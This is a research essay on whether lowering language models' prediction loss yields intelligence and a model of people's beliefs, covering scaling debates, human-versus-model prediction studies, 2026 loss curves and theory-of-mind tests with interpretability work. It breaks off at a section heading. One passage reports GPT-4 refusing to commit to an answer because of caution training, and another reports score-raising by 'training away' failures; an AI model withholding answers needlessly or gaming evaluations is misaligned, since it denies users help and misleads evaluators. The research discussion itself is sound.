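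Gwern found the thesis "logically impeccable" but for a long time unconvincing, because it resembled a magic trick. The thesis shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but leaves open whether any real model would reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, and the models might be far too small, have the wrong design, or use all their capacity to learn more facts. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it was much more capable than GPT-2, although OpenAI had changed little except the model's size.

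### Nostalgebraist's fourth step

The blogger nostalgebraist thought that GPT-3 showed much less than this. Their July 2021 post, *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), broke the optimists' case into four steps.

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more computation and data, without new ideas.
2. The loss might go on falling all the way to the entropy floor, although it might also stop earlier, at patterns too hard for the models.
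3. A model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on an obscure branch of mathematics, or play every part in a debate between leading economists, including their biases.
4. Lower loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

The blogger accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Even if enough scale yields human-level intelligence, "enough" could mean ten times the computation or 10¹⁰⁰ times. In the worst case, most of the abilities people care about appear only with the last small reduction in loss before the entropy floor. That reduction could be too small to tell apart from sampling noise on a test set of ordinary size.

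Gwern and nost both expect the deepest abilities to reduce prediction error by the fewest bits. Gwern takes this to mean that the last bits are especially valuable, while nost draws the more pessimistic conclusion that they are hard to reach.

However, averaging makes this small share of the error look less important to training than it is. At the pronoun in the sentence about Janelle, a model that guesses has a full bit of error, and the training program adjusts its parameters in response. But such moments are rare. A pronoun appears every few sentences, while a plot that depends on who knows about whose plan may produce only one informative word in a whole chapter.

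The post also explains why progress might be gradual. Raising the probability of a true token from 0.001 to 0.011 reduces the loss on that token by about 3.5 bits, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces it by about 0.03. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving where it is worst. According to nost, this makes models passable at nearly everything while they are still small, and larger models then make the same blunders less often. For example, in a GPT-3 sample summarizing a Harry Potter film, the headmaster, Dumbledore, explicitly dies and is later found in the hospital wing. The post predicted that GPT-4 would make this kind of mistake a little less often.

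Another complaint was that asking a base model questions is a poor way to measure its intelligence. The model is trained to continue text as the likely writer would, mistakes included, so its answers may not be the best it can give. An experimenter who wants to know what a mouse has learned puts food at the end of the maze. The equivalent for a language model is to train it a little on the task. OpenAI compared GPT-3, which had seen only some worked examples in its prompt, with BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller that researchers had trained in this way. BERT-Large did about as well on most of the tasks, so either GPT-3 could do far more than its answers showed, or being 500 times larger had helped very little.

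By November 2021 the blogger no longer endorsed everything in the draft. One of the notes added that month mentions BIG-Bench, a project that tested models of different sizes on many tasks. Its early results included two tasks on which performance rose smoothly with model size and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

### How well people predict text

If removing the last bits of prediction error requires human understanding, people should already predict text better than models do, and the difference should show how far models still have to go. Gwern made this comparison and wrote that people can achieve about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits better than the models of the time, and that this gap contained "everything" the models lacked.

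The figure of 0.7 is near the bottom of a range that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. Shannon asked people to guess the next character of an English text, and from their guesses he estimated its entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. His subjects might not have predicted the text that well themselves, because they only made guesses and never had to state probabilities. The range is roughly the loss that could be achieved by converting their guesses into probabilities as well as possible. Someone who guesses well but is badly overconfident would have a much higher loss.

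Later estimates of human performance were no more reliable. One widely repeated comparison gave people a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 a perplexity of 20.5. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so 12 means that the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words.) Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The researchers in that study had plotted the ratings against the perplexities of some weak models and extended the curve far beyond the data, to the point where human writing would lie. In a footnote, Gwern used the 12, among other figures, to guess that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's. Gwern also estimated that closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation,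 but called the extrapolation irresponsible.

Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at predicting the next token. In their first experiment, 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses stayed between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't help much. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so part of it was due to the way the text was split into tokens, or something related to it.

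Guessing the likeliest token is not quite the task that models train on, so a second experiment estimated people's loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The researchers instead showed each participant a passage and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one proposed by GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, and asked how likely each was. If a person's odds between the true token and every alternative are known, the probability that the person gives the true token follows from them:

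h(true) = 1 / Σ (h(x) / h(true))

where h is the person's probability and the sum runs over all tokens x, including the true one. Most of the sum comes from a few likely alternatives, so a small weighted sample is enough for an estimate. From 1,640 such comparisons, the researchers concluded that people have a higher loss than GPT-2-small.

The second result is less certain than the first. Players could choose only among 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally bad at stating probabilities. The sampling method could also be off by up to about half a bit, although the gap between people and models was much larger.

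GPT-2-small wrote text that soon became incoherent, while the people in the experiment could all write sensible English. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing and predicting are very different tasks. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to give suitable odds to all of them. Someone writing a story can say that the heroine is a nurse and carry on. Predicting the story well depends on details such as how much more common nurses are than glaziers in stories of that kind, how the website spells "adviser", and which surnames go with which towns. None of these details makes a story more coherent, and some of them take more memory than a person has.

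A model can have a lower prediction loss than a person and still write worse. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, for example, the model's loss might be half a bit lower than a person's on each of 990 tokens, because it estimates frequencies better, and 8 bits higher on each of the other 10, where the story has to stay coherent. The model's total loss would then be 495 − 80 = 415 bits lower, but a reader would still find ten places where the story stops making sense.

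This undermines the use of human loss as the threshold for human-level understanding. Gwern asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted *every* string as well as a person does, which is a far stronger condition than a better average. Greene's downloadable model compressed recent news to about 0.60 bits per byte, below Gwern's 0.7 (though on different text), and nobody takes this to mean that it understands everything a person understands. The idea that the deepest abilities save few bits still stands, and it helps explain why models predict better on average, because people have those abilities but predict everything else worse.

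### The loss curves of 2026

For several years, outsiders could only guess how far the leading companies had lowered their models' prediction error, until Pachocki's post of November 2026 gave figures for OpenAI's models. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

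These losses are measured per token using natural logarithms, as Raschka explains, so they can't be compared directly with Gwern's bits per character. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the true token a probability of about 37%. At 0.91 the probability is 40%, and at 0.76 it is 47%. From GPT-3.5 to a model that does new mathematics, the loss fell by only about a third of a bit per token.

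Most of the fall is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes less than one at the later rate.

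More computation alone should not produce such a bend. Under the formula that Gwern quotes for GPT-3, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 10%, so each successive reduction is smaller than the last. Steady growth in computation should therefore produce a curve that flattens.

Better training methods are one possible explanation. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz says that a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, gave similar evidence when he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the state of the art, each used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and often far fewer. He said that people usually overestimate the figure (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

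Changes in the training data might also contribute. Raschka expects some of the gains in this kind of training to come from working out how much code to include. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so a model trained on more code would score better even if it were no better at predicting letters or novels.

The bend could also be partly an artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the later models look worse than they were. That would hide some progress between 2023 and 2025 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it could not by itself produce a fall two years after the change.

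Anthropic published its own curve in response on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the loss of Anthropic's models falling from the first Claude model in 2023 onwards. 机器之心 reports that the last points are three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than any model the company has released. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights.

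### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Pachocki had proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development, and in his post Kaplan mainly argues that this would not be enough. He objects, among other things, that developers can change the loss by changing how they arrange the training or format the test, and that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

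The second objection comes with figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's composite index of ability.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The near-equal losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, are therefore part of a wider pattern.

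Lower loss still seems to improve scores by itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long written reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. But this is only one pair of models, and they differ in other ways too.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 has two possible explanations, and only one supports the argument from prediction. Prediction may already have taught the base model most of what o3 can do, and reinforcement learning got the model to use those abilities. In that case, the abilities appeared at a higher loss than anyone would have inferred from GPT-4o's answers, which supports premise 3. Or reinforcement learning may have taught the model to do things that prediction never had, and then those abilities don't support the argument.

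The data don't separate the two. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress on several measures sped up at around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning. All three changes came within a few months of each other. An index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on work under those conditions. If so, some of the gain on the other measures is skill at the kinds of task that models have practised, because a general release of hidden ability should have shown up on WeirdML V2 as well.

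The 2021 forecast was that larger models would be useful but banal, that they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. It was wrong about what language models would become, since one has now produced new mathematics. It did somewhat better as a claim about scale alone, but that claim was hardly tested for most of the time between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, when OpenAI's loss barely moved and its models improved by other means. The loss fell steeply in 2026 and the new results followed within months, though the models that produced them had also been through extensive post-training. Another guess in nost's post, that language models might end up as parts of a more general system, looks rather good.

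The fourth step looks much stronger for mathematics than it did in 2021. The abilities appeared with a drop in loss of 0.15, which is easy to see on a chart, rather than with a reduction too small to measure. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In 2020 Gwern asked what a further reduction would bring and answered "I don't know". Six years later Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had made such a prediction.

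### What a test on code leaves out

None of this is direct evidence about modelling people, because OpenAI measures its loss on its own private code. A test is worthless if the model has already read the answers, and almost everything else worth testing on is somewhere on the internet. The notes published as *GPT 4.5* quote a member of OpenAI's team, which jokes that a model *is* its loss on that code, as saying that the internal codebase, "which we know is not out there", is still its best test.

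Code does record some of what programmers were thinking. A predictor that works out a function's purpose from its first lines will do better on the rest, and a comment such as "this should never happen" expresses a belief, which may be false. But a program must run, and its next token is predictable mostly because of the logic of the language and the names already defined. Predicting it rarely requires understanding jealousy, tact or deceit. A model could therefore gain the whole 0.15 without getting any better at predicting the dinner party in Gwern's novel.

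The choice of text may matter less than this. Ivanov's estimate of how fast open models improve at a fixed loss was about the same whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of training text. Loss on code may therefore be a fair stand-in for loss on ordinary writing, at least among open models. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models.

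Even a loss measured on novels would reveal little about whether a model tracks minds, as Janelle's pronoun illustrates. If one word in 1,700 depends on keeping track of what a character falsely believes, a model could get all of those words wrong or all of them right with almost the same average loss. An experimenter has to score the model on those words alone, using stories in which a reader who ignored the character's belief would expect a different word.

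## Whether language models keep track of what people believe and want

Researchers have directly studied whether language models keep track of people's beliefs. Some give a model stories in which a character is wrong about something and check whether it predicts what the character will think or do. Others look inside the network for a state that tracks the character's belief. Most have studied post-trained models, but post-training could have added the ability or hidden it, so only tests on base models show directly what a network learns from prediction.

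### The agent-model hypothesis

Much of this work bears on an idea from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas argued that when a model predicts text, it sometimes forms a rough and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of the people the text mentions. This representation then affects what the model predicts next, much as a writer's beliefs affect what they write. For example, hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, so to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to estimate what else someone with that belief would believe.

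Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes. He trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles, without labels showing who wrote which. Halfway through a new article, a linear formula applied to the network's internal numbers identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to its average for one type of author, it produced that type's kind of text 89% of the time.

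In this encyclopedia, though, an author's beliefs are just a list of the sentences the author might write, so a network that tracks the kind of text automatically tracks the beliefs too. The same ambiguity affects a well-known result with real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The activity of one neuron indicated with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. The neuron may track the reviewer's attitude or the vocabulary that goes with it.

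The evidence about desires is less direct. Andreas cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who wrote questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. They put these questions to several models, most of them base models. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who wanted to tell the truth, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave any information about the questions, so the answers changed because a different sort of person seemed to be giving them.

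Andreas called this evidence a set of narrow slices, useful for specific tasks, and not a general representation of beliefs or desires. He also called his picture of an author with an intention a simplification, because people write some text with no particular intention to communicate, and computer programs generate some of the rest. Since the training text comes from many people who contradict each other, he saw no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything. It would represent only the beliefs of whichever author the current text suggests.

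His paper includes a passage by an early post-trained version of GPT-3 that no author with a coherent set of beliefs would write. The model wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always used to make it for them as a child.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists have asked children about characters with false beliefs since 1983, when Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses stories like this one:

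David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out again for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to chill it. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to predict the next word.

The wine is in the fridge, but the right word is "garage" because David didn't see Marta move it. In a matching version of the story, David is at home when she moves the wine, and the right word is "fridge". A predictor that ignored what David had seen would give the same word both times. Trott and colleagues mention each place exactly twice and vary which comes first and which last, so counting words or repeating the latest place doesn't help.

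### The dispute over GPT-3.5

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass such tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives the score of GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, as 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski published a revised study in 2024. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for this version, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either the models had acquired a theory of mind or the tests that psychologists had used for decades don't measure one.

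In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. It still predicted this after Ullman changed the story so that the belief no longer made sense.

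| Story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original (chocolate is correct) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, which has the same plot as the one about the wine, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The model seems to have learned a rule that people in such stories look in the wrong place. It was also sensitive to details unrelated to minds. On one question about the transparent bag, a stray double space in the prompt changed its preferred answer from popcorn to chocolate.

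Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised products rather than learned to multiply.

This argument assumes that people find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Their main study compared post-trained models with people on a range of tests, using 1,907 human participants in all. People and models both gave almost perfect answers on standard false-belief stories. The researchers then gave altered stories like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations, so the alterations are evidently less trivial than they look. The models did even worse, as they had for Ullman.

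Models fail some of these tests for reasons that have little to do with minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story of the transparent bag a little at a time to find where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this knowledge about transparent objects and still represent Sam's beliefs.

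Strachan and colleagues also found a case in which post-training may have hidden an ability. In one story, Jill has just bought some curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story didn't say, which counts as a wrong answer. When the researchers instead asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. They suggest that measures to make the model cautious had stopped it from committing itself. By contrast, the post-trained version of Llama 2 scored better than people on the original question, but apparently because it tended to say that characters didn't know things, whatever the story.

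### Base models and false beliefs

Trott and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about prediction. They tested 41 models that anyone can download, 20 of them base models, on 192 short passages like the one about the wine. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as the next word, without asking it any questions. For human performance, they used an earlier study in which 613 people each completed one passage.

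People chose the right place 82.7% of the time. The best models reached 74.5%, and all 41 models averaged 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 14 of the models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object move, always in the right direction.

The 13-billion-parameter base version of the OLMo 2 model and its post-trained versions were among the best performers. Across the whole sample, neither post-training nor the amount of training text made a significant difference to accuracy, but models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher. Even the larger models that the researchers tested separately, with around 70 billion parameters, scored no more than 73.4%.

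These results give premise 2 limited support. Training on prediction alone can make a network sensitive to what a character has seen, though less sensitive than people are. Shlegeris and colleagues had found that even very small models beat people at predicting ordinary text. But people beat all 41 models at predicting the one word that depends on David's belief. One would expect this if tracking beliefs improves prediction only slightly overall and models learn it late.

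All of these models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores don't show where progress will stop.

### From what people believe to what they do

Novels and letters seldom state what someone believes. More often they describe what someone does, such as walking to the garage, and a model has to predict that action. Tests that ask only about beliefs may therefore overestimate how much a model's understanding of beliefs helps it predict text.

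In one story from another set, BigToM, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk without Noor seeing. The model has to choose between two answers about either what Noor believes is in the pitcher or what she will do next. The table shows the accuracy of several models of that period on stories in which the character's belief is false, as reported in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024).

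| Model | Type | What the character believes | What the character will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | base | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | post-trained | 69% | 19% |
| Claude 2 | post-trained | 75% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | post-trained | 98% | 81% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5's 19% means it usually predicted that characters would act on the truth, even in the kind of story where it could usually state the false belief correctly. GPT-4 had largely closed this gap. Readers of novels constantly infer what characters believe from what they do, but when GPT-4 was asked to make this inference, it was right only 53% of the time if the belief was false.

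Part of the gap between beliefs and actions may come from the wording. Trott and colleagues ended half of their passages with "thinks the wine is in the" and the other half with "looks for the wine in the". Models favoured the outdated place more after "thinks", whether or not the character had seen the move, and people did too, by about as much as the typical model. Saying that someone "thinks" something often hints that it isn't so. A model can learn this hint from word statistics, and the hint helps it on stories about false beliefs even if it doesn't follow the story.

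The problem persists in more recent models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, reports that the leading models match people on many of these tests, but that small changes in format still disrupt their performance and that they don't always act in line with the mental states they have correctly described. Lupu and colleagues (2026) had models play Decrypto, a word game in which players must consider what their teammates and opponents know. The models did worse than both people and simple programs that compare the meanings of words.

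### What a test score can show

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of this dispute comes from confusion about what is being disputed. Both sides can be right, because researchers who credit models with a theory of mind mostly mean that the models give the same answers as people, while those who deny it mostly mean that the models don't arrive at the answers in the same way.

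Their example is the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals. The example also answers Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can measure one thing in children and another in machines.

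Hu and colleagues describe several ways a score can mislead. If Anne left her fork in the kitchen and Sally moved it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. A company may also train its model on the examples an earlier version got wrong, which raises the score without changing the model's underlying method. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing models that anyone can download, because those stay fixed. Tests can also underestimate models, because a story that is harder to follow makes a model more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to belief, as with the transparent bag.

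Premise 2 requires a model to have an internal state that tracks people's beliefs, but it doesn't require the model to reason about people the way people do. No test score can establish that such a state exists, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

### Reading a character's belief from the network

Zhu and colleagues searched for such a state in the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The method has four steps.

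1. Give the model a story followed by a statement, such as the one about Noor followed by "The milk pitcher contains oat milk".
2. Record the numbers that each attention head produces at the last token.
3. Label each example twice, according to whether the statement is true and whether the character believes it.
4. For each head, fit a linear formula that predicts the labels from the numbers, and test the formula on new stories.

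Many attention heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most carried none about whether the character believed it, but the character's belief could be read from a small group in the middle layers with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that takes video as input.

This is only a correlation, which is weak evidence. The story says "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk", so a formula could work out what Noor believes from almost any record of those words, even if the network never used the record that way. The experiment with small transformers that encode an ideal observer's beliefs also left open whether the network uses the information.

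Experimenters can help test whether a model's internal state affects its answer by changing only that state, keeping the text the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues shifted the numbers in the most informative attention heads in the direction their formula associated with "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%, while shifting the same heads in random directions left it at 33%. The model evidently contained information about the character's belief that it mostly failed to use.

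An intervention can also raise a score simply by making the model more likely to say that characters are mistaken, which helps on stories where they are and hurts on stories where they aren't. The fairest measure is therefore how often the model gets both versions of a story right. In Mistral, this rose from 31% to 58%, so the improvement was real. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

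The states are also less stable than one would expect if the model firmly grasped the story. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research in which a model's representation of the facts hardly varied with the wording of the prompt, but its representation of other people's beliefs changed even when prompts differed in ways that should not matter.

### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how language models get from a story to an answer about what a character believes. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The prompt then asks what Carla believes is in her container.

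In roughly layers 20 to 34, the network marks each person and each container as the first or second in the story. It then copies these marks to the word for the drink, so that "coffee" carries a tag meaning "second person, second container". When the question comes, the network makes a matching tag at the end of the prompt and uses it to find the right drink. At first it retrieves only the information that the answer is the second drink. It retrieves the word "coffee" later, between layers 52 and 56. The researchers call each retrieval a lookback.

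They tested this account by copying internal states into Bob and Carla's story from another story, in which Carla came first and the drinks were different, so the correct answer was "tea". When they copied the state at the end of the prompt from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the state already contained that word. When they copied it from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense only if the copied state meant "the first drink", which is beer in Bob and Carla's story. An intervention that merely disrupted the model would be very unlikely to produce "beer" repeatedly, so this experiment is more convincing than one that only raises a score.

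The computation described so far only tracks who put what where, so none of it is specific to beliefs. Beliefs become relevant when the story says whether Bob can see Carla's actions. The network attaches another tag to this sentence and uses it when processing the question. The researchers took a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and replaced the network's internal state for the sentence saying so with the state from a story in which he can. When asked what Bob believes is in Carla's container, the model then named the drink instead of answering "unknown".

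Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in two other post-trained models, and on the BigToM stories as well as their own. They used only examples that the model answered correctly, 80 in each experiment, so their account explains how the model reaches correct answers but offers little explanation of its errors.

### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

A network might have learned a routine for stories about characters who leave the room, or something more general. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared false beliefs with two other things that can be out of date. One was a photograph, which still shows an object in its old place after someone has moved the object. The other was a list in the programming language Python. A copy of a list keeps the old values when a programmer changes the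 original, but if the programmer only gives the list a second name, both names show the change.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is post-trained. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into another and measured how much the answer changed. One group of heads, around layers 29 to 35, responded to whether a belief, photograph or list no longer matched the facts. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. The pattern of heads that mattered for outdated beliefs was very similar to the pattern for copied lists, with a correlation of 0.90, and similar to the pattern for photographs, at 0.76.

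The internal signal from one task could also replace the signal from another. A push computed only from photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs 111% as far as a push computed from belief stories, and one computed from Python programs shifted them 75% as far. The push from belief stories transferred less well, with 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on Python.

This makes it unlikely that the model had just memorised stories about marbles and baskets. But the heads that Sahin and colleagues identified are not specialised for reasoning about minds. People seem to differ, because one region of the human brain responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs. The researchers do not rule out that the model has other machinery used only for beliefs.

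The finding fits the argument from compression, since one method for beliefs, photographs and lists takes less capacity than three. It also resembles the clerk's tally, which worked equally well for a faulty thermometer. The signal meets the definition of a model of a mind because it tracks whether a character's belief is out of date and the network uses it to predict the answer. But it represents little about the character that couldn't also be said of a photograph, which can be out of date too.

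The result gives limited support to premise 2, partly because Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the heads form while the network learns to predict text or only in post-training. Trott found that base models do about as well as post-trained ones, which makes it plausible that the heads form while the network learns to predict text, but that finding is based on test scores, not on examining the inside of a network.

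The stories that Sahin and colleagues used also all have the same simple structure, with a single change that someone sees or misses. Sclar and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate stories in which characters come and go, move things and tell each other about it, and searched for the ones that were hardest for models. On those, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. Sahin and colleagues have not tested whether the same heads matter in such stories, or in ones where a character changes their mind more than once. Unlike a photograph, which stays the same when the world changes, a belief can be revised. If David finds no wine in the garage, he will wonder who has been home and try the fridge.

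## How well language models predict real people

In the stories about wine and garages, the text contains everything a reader needs to find the one right answer. Real people are harder to predict, and if the counterargument to premise 3 is right, language models should be unable to predict them well. Researchers have compared models' predictions with the recorded answers and choices of thousands of people. The models make many mistakes, but a mistake supports the counterargument only if a better model of the person would have avoided it.

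### Why a prediction about a person can fail

In his essay on predictors and imitators, Yudkowsky imagines someone who is told to make up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that had heard the first three words, and had perhaps read all of this person's social media posts, might give "mongo" a 20% probability. He argues that such a mind would be much smarter than the speaker.

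A predictor's failure to guess that a stranger will say "mongo" is almost no evidence about how well it understands minds. The languages the speaker heard as a child might make "mongo" more likely, but the predictor has no information about them. The choice may also be partly random. Kulveit similarly distinguishes systematic human errors, such as always misspelling "separate", which a predictor can learn to expect, from random ones, such as a slip of the finger.

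The formula for prediction loss can be extended to separate these causes. Let x be the person's next word or answer, c what the predictor has seen, and z everything else about the person that affects x. Then

expected loss = H(x | c, z) + I(x; z | c) + D

H(x | c, z) is the randomness that would remain for someone who knew every relevant fact about the person. I(x; z | c) is the missing information, the number of bits by which knowing the unseen facts would reduce the entropy. D is the extra loss caused by faults in the predictor's model. Randomness and missing information together make up the entropy floor. The counterargument is that the loss stops falling before it reaches that floor, so only D can support it.

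Suppose half of a town supports a new bypass and half opposes it, and people give pollsters their own side's answer 90% of the time. A predictor who knows which side someone is on has an expected loss of 0.47 bits, all from randomness in the answers. A second predictor, who doesn't know, can do no better than 1 bit, and the extra 0.53 bits come from the missing information. A third wrongly believes that nearly everyone wants the bypass, so always gives "yes" a probability of 90% and has an expected loss of 1.74 bits. The further 0.74 bits come from this faulty model of the town.

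### How often people repeat their own answers

Researchers can only estimate a real person's randomness indirectly, by asking the same people the same questions again, often two weeks later, and counting how often the answers agree. In many studies, they then divide a model's accuracy by this retest consistency and report the result as a percentage.

Retest consistency is a useful yardstick, but a predictor can exceed it. In the bypass example, people repeat their answer with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, yet a predictor that knows which side they favour is right 90% of the time. The predictor does better because it can always choose the more likely answer, whereas both answers in a retest contain some randomness.

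Dividing a model's accuracy by people's retest consistency can also overstate how well the model predicts individuals, because many questions have one answer that most people give. A model that had learned only these common answers would score well without any information about the individuals. A fair assessment would therefore compare the model's accuracy with both that simple baseline and the retest consistency.

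### A thousand people and their interviews

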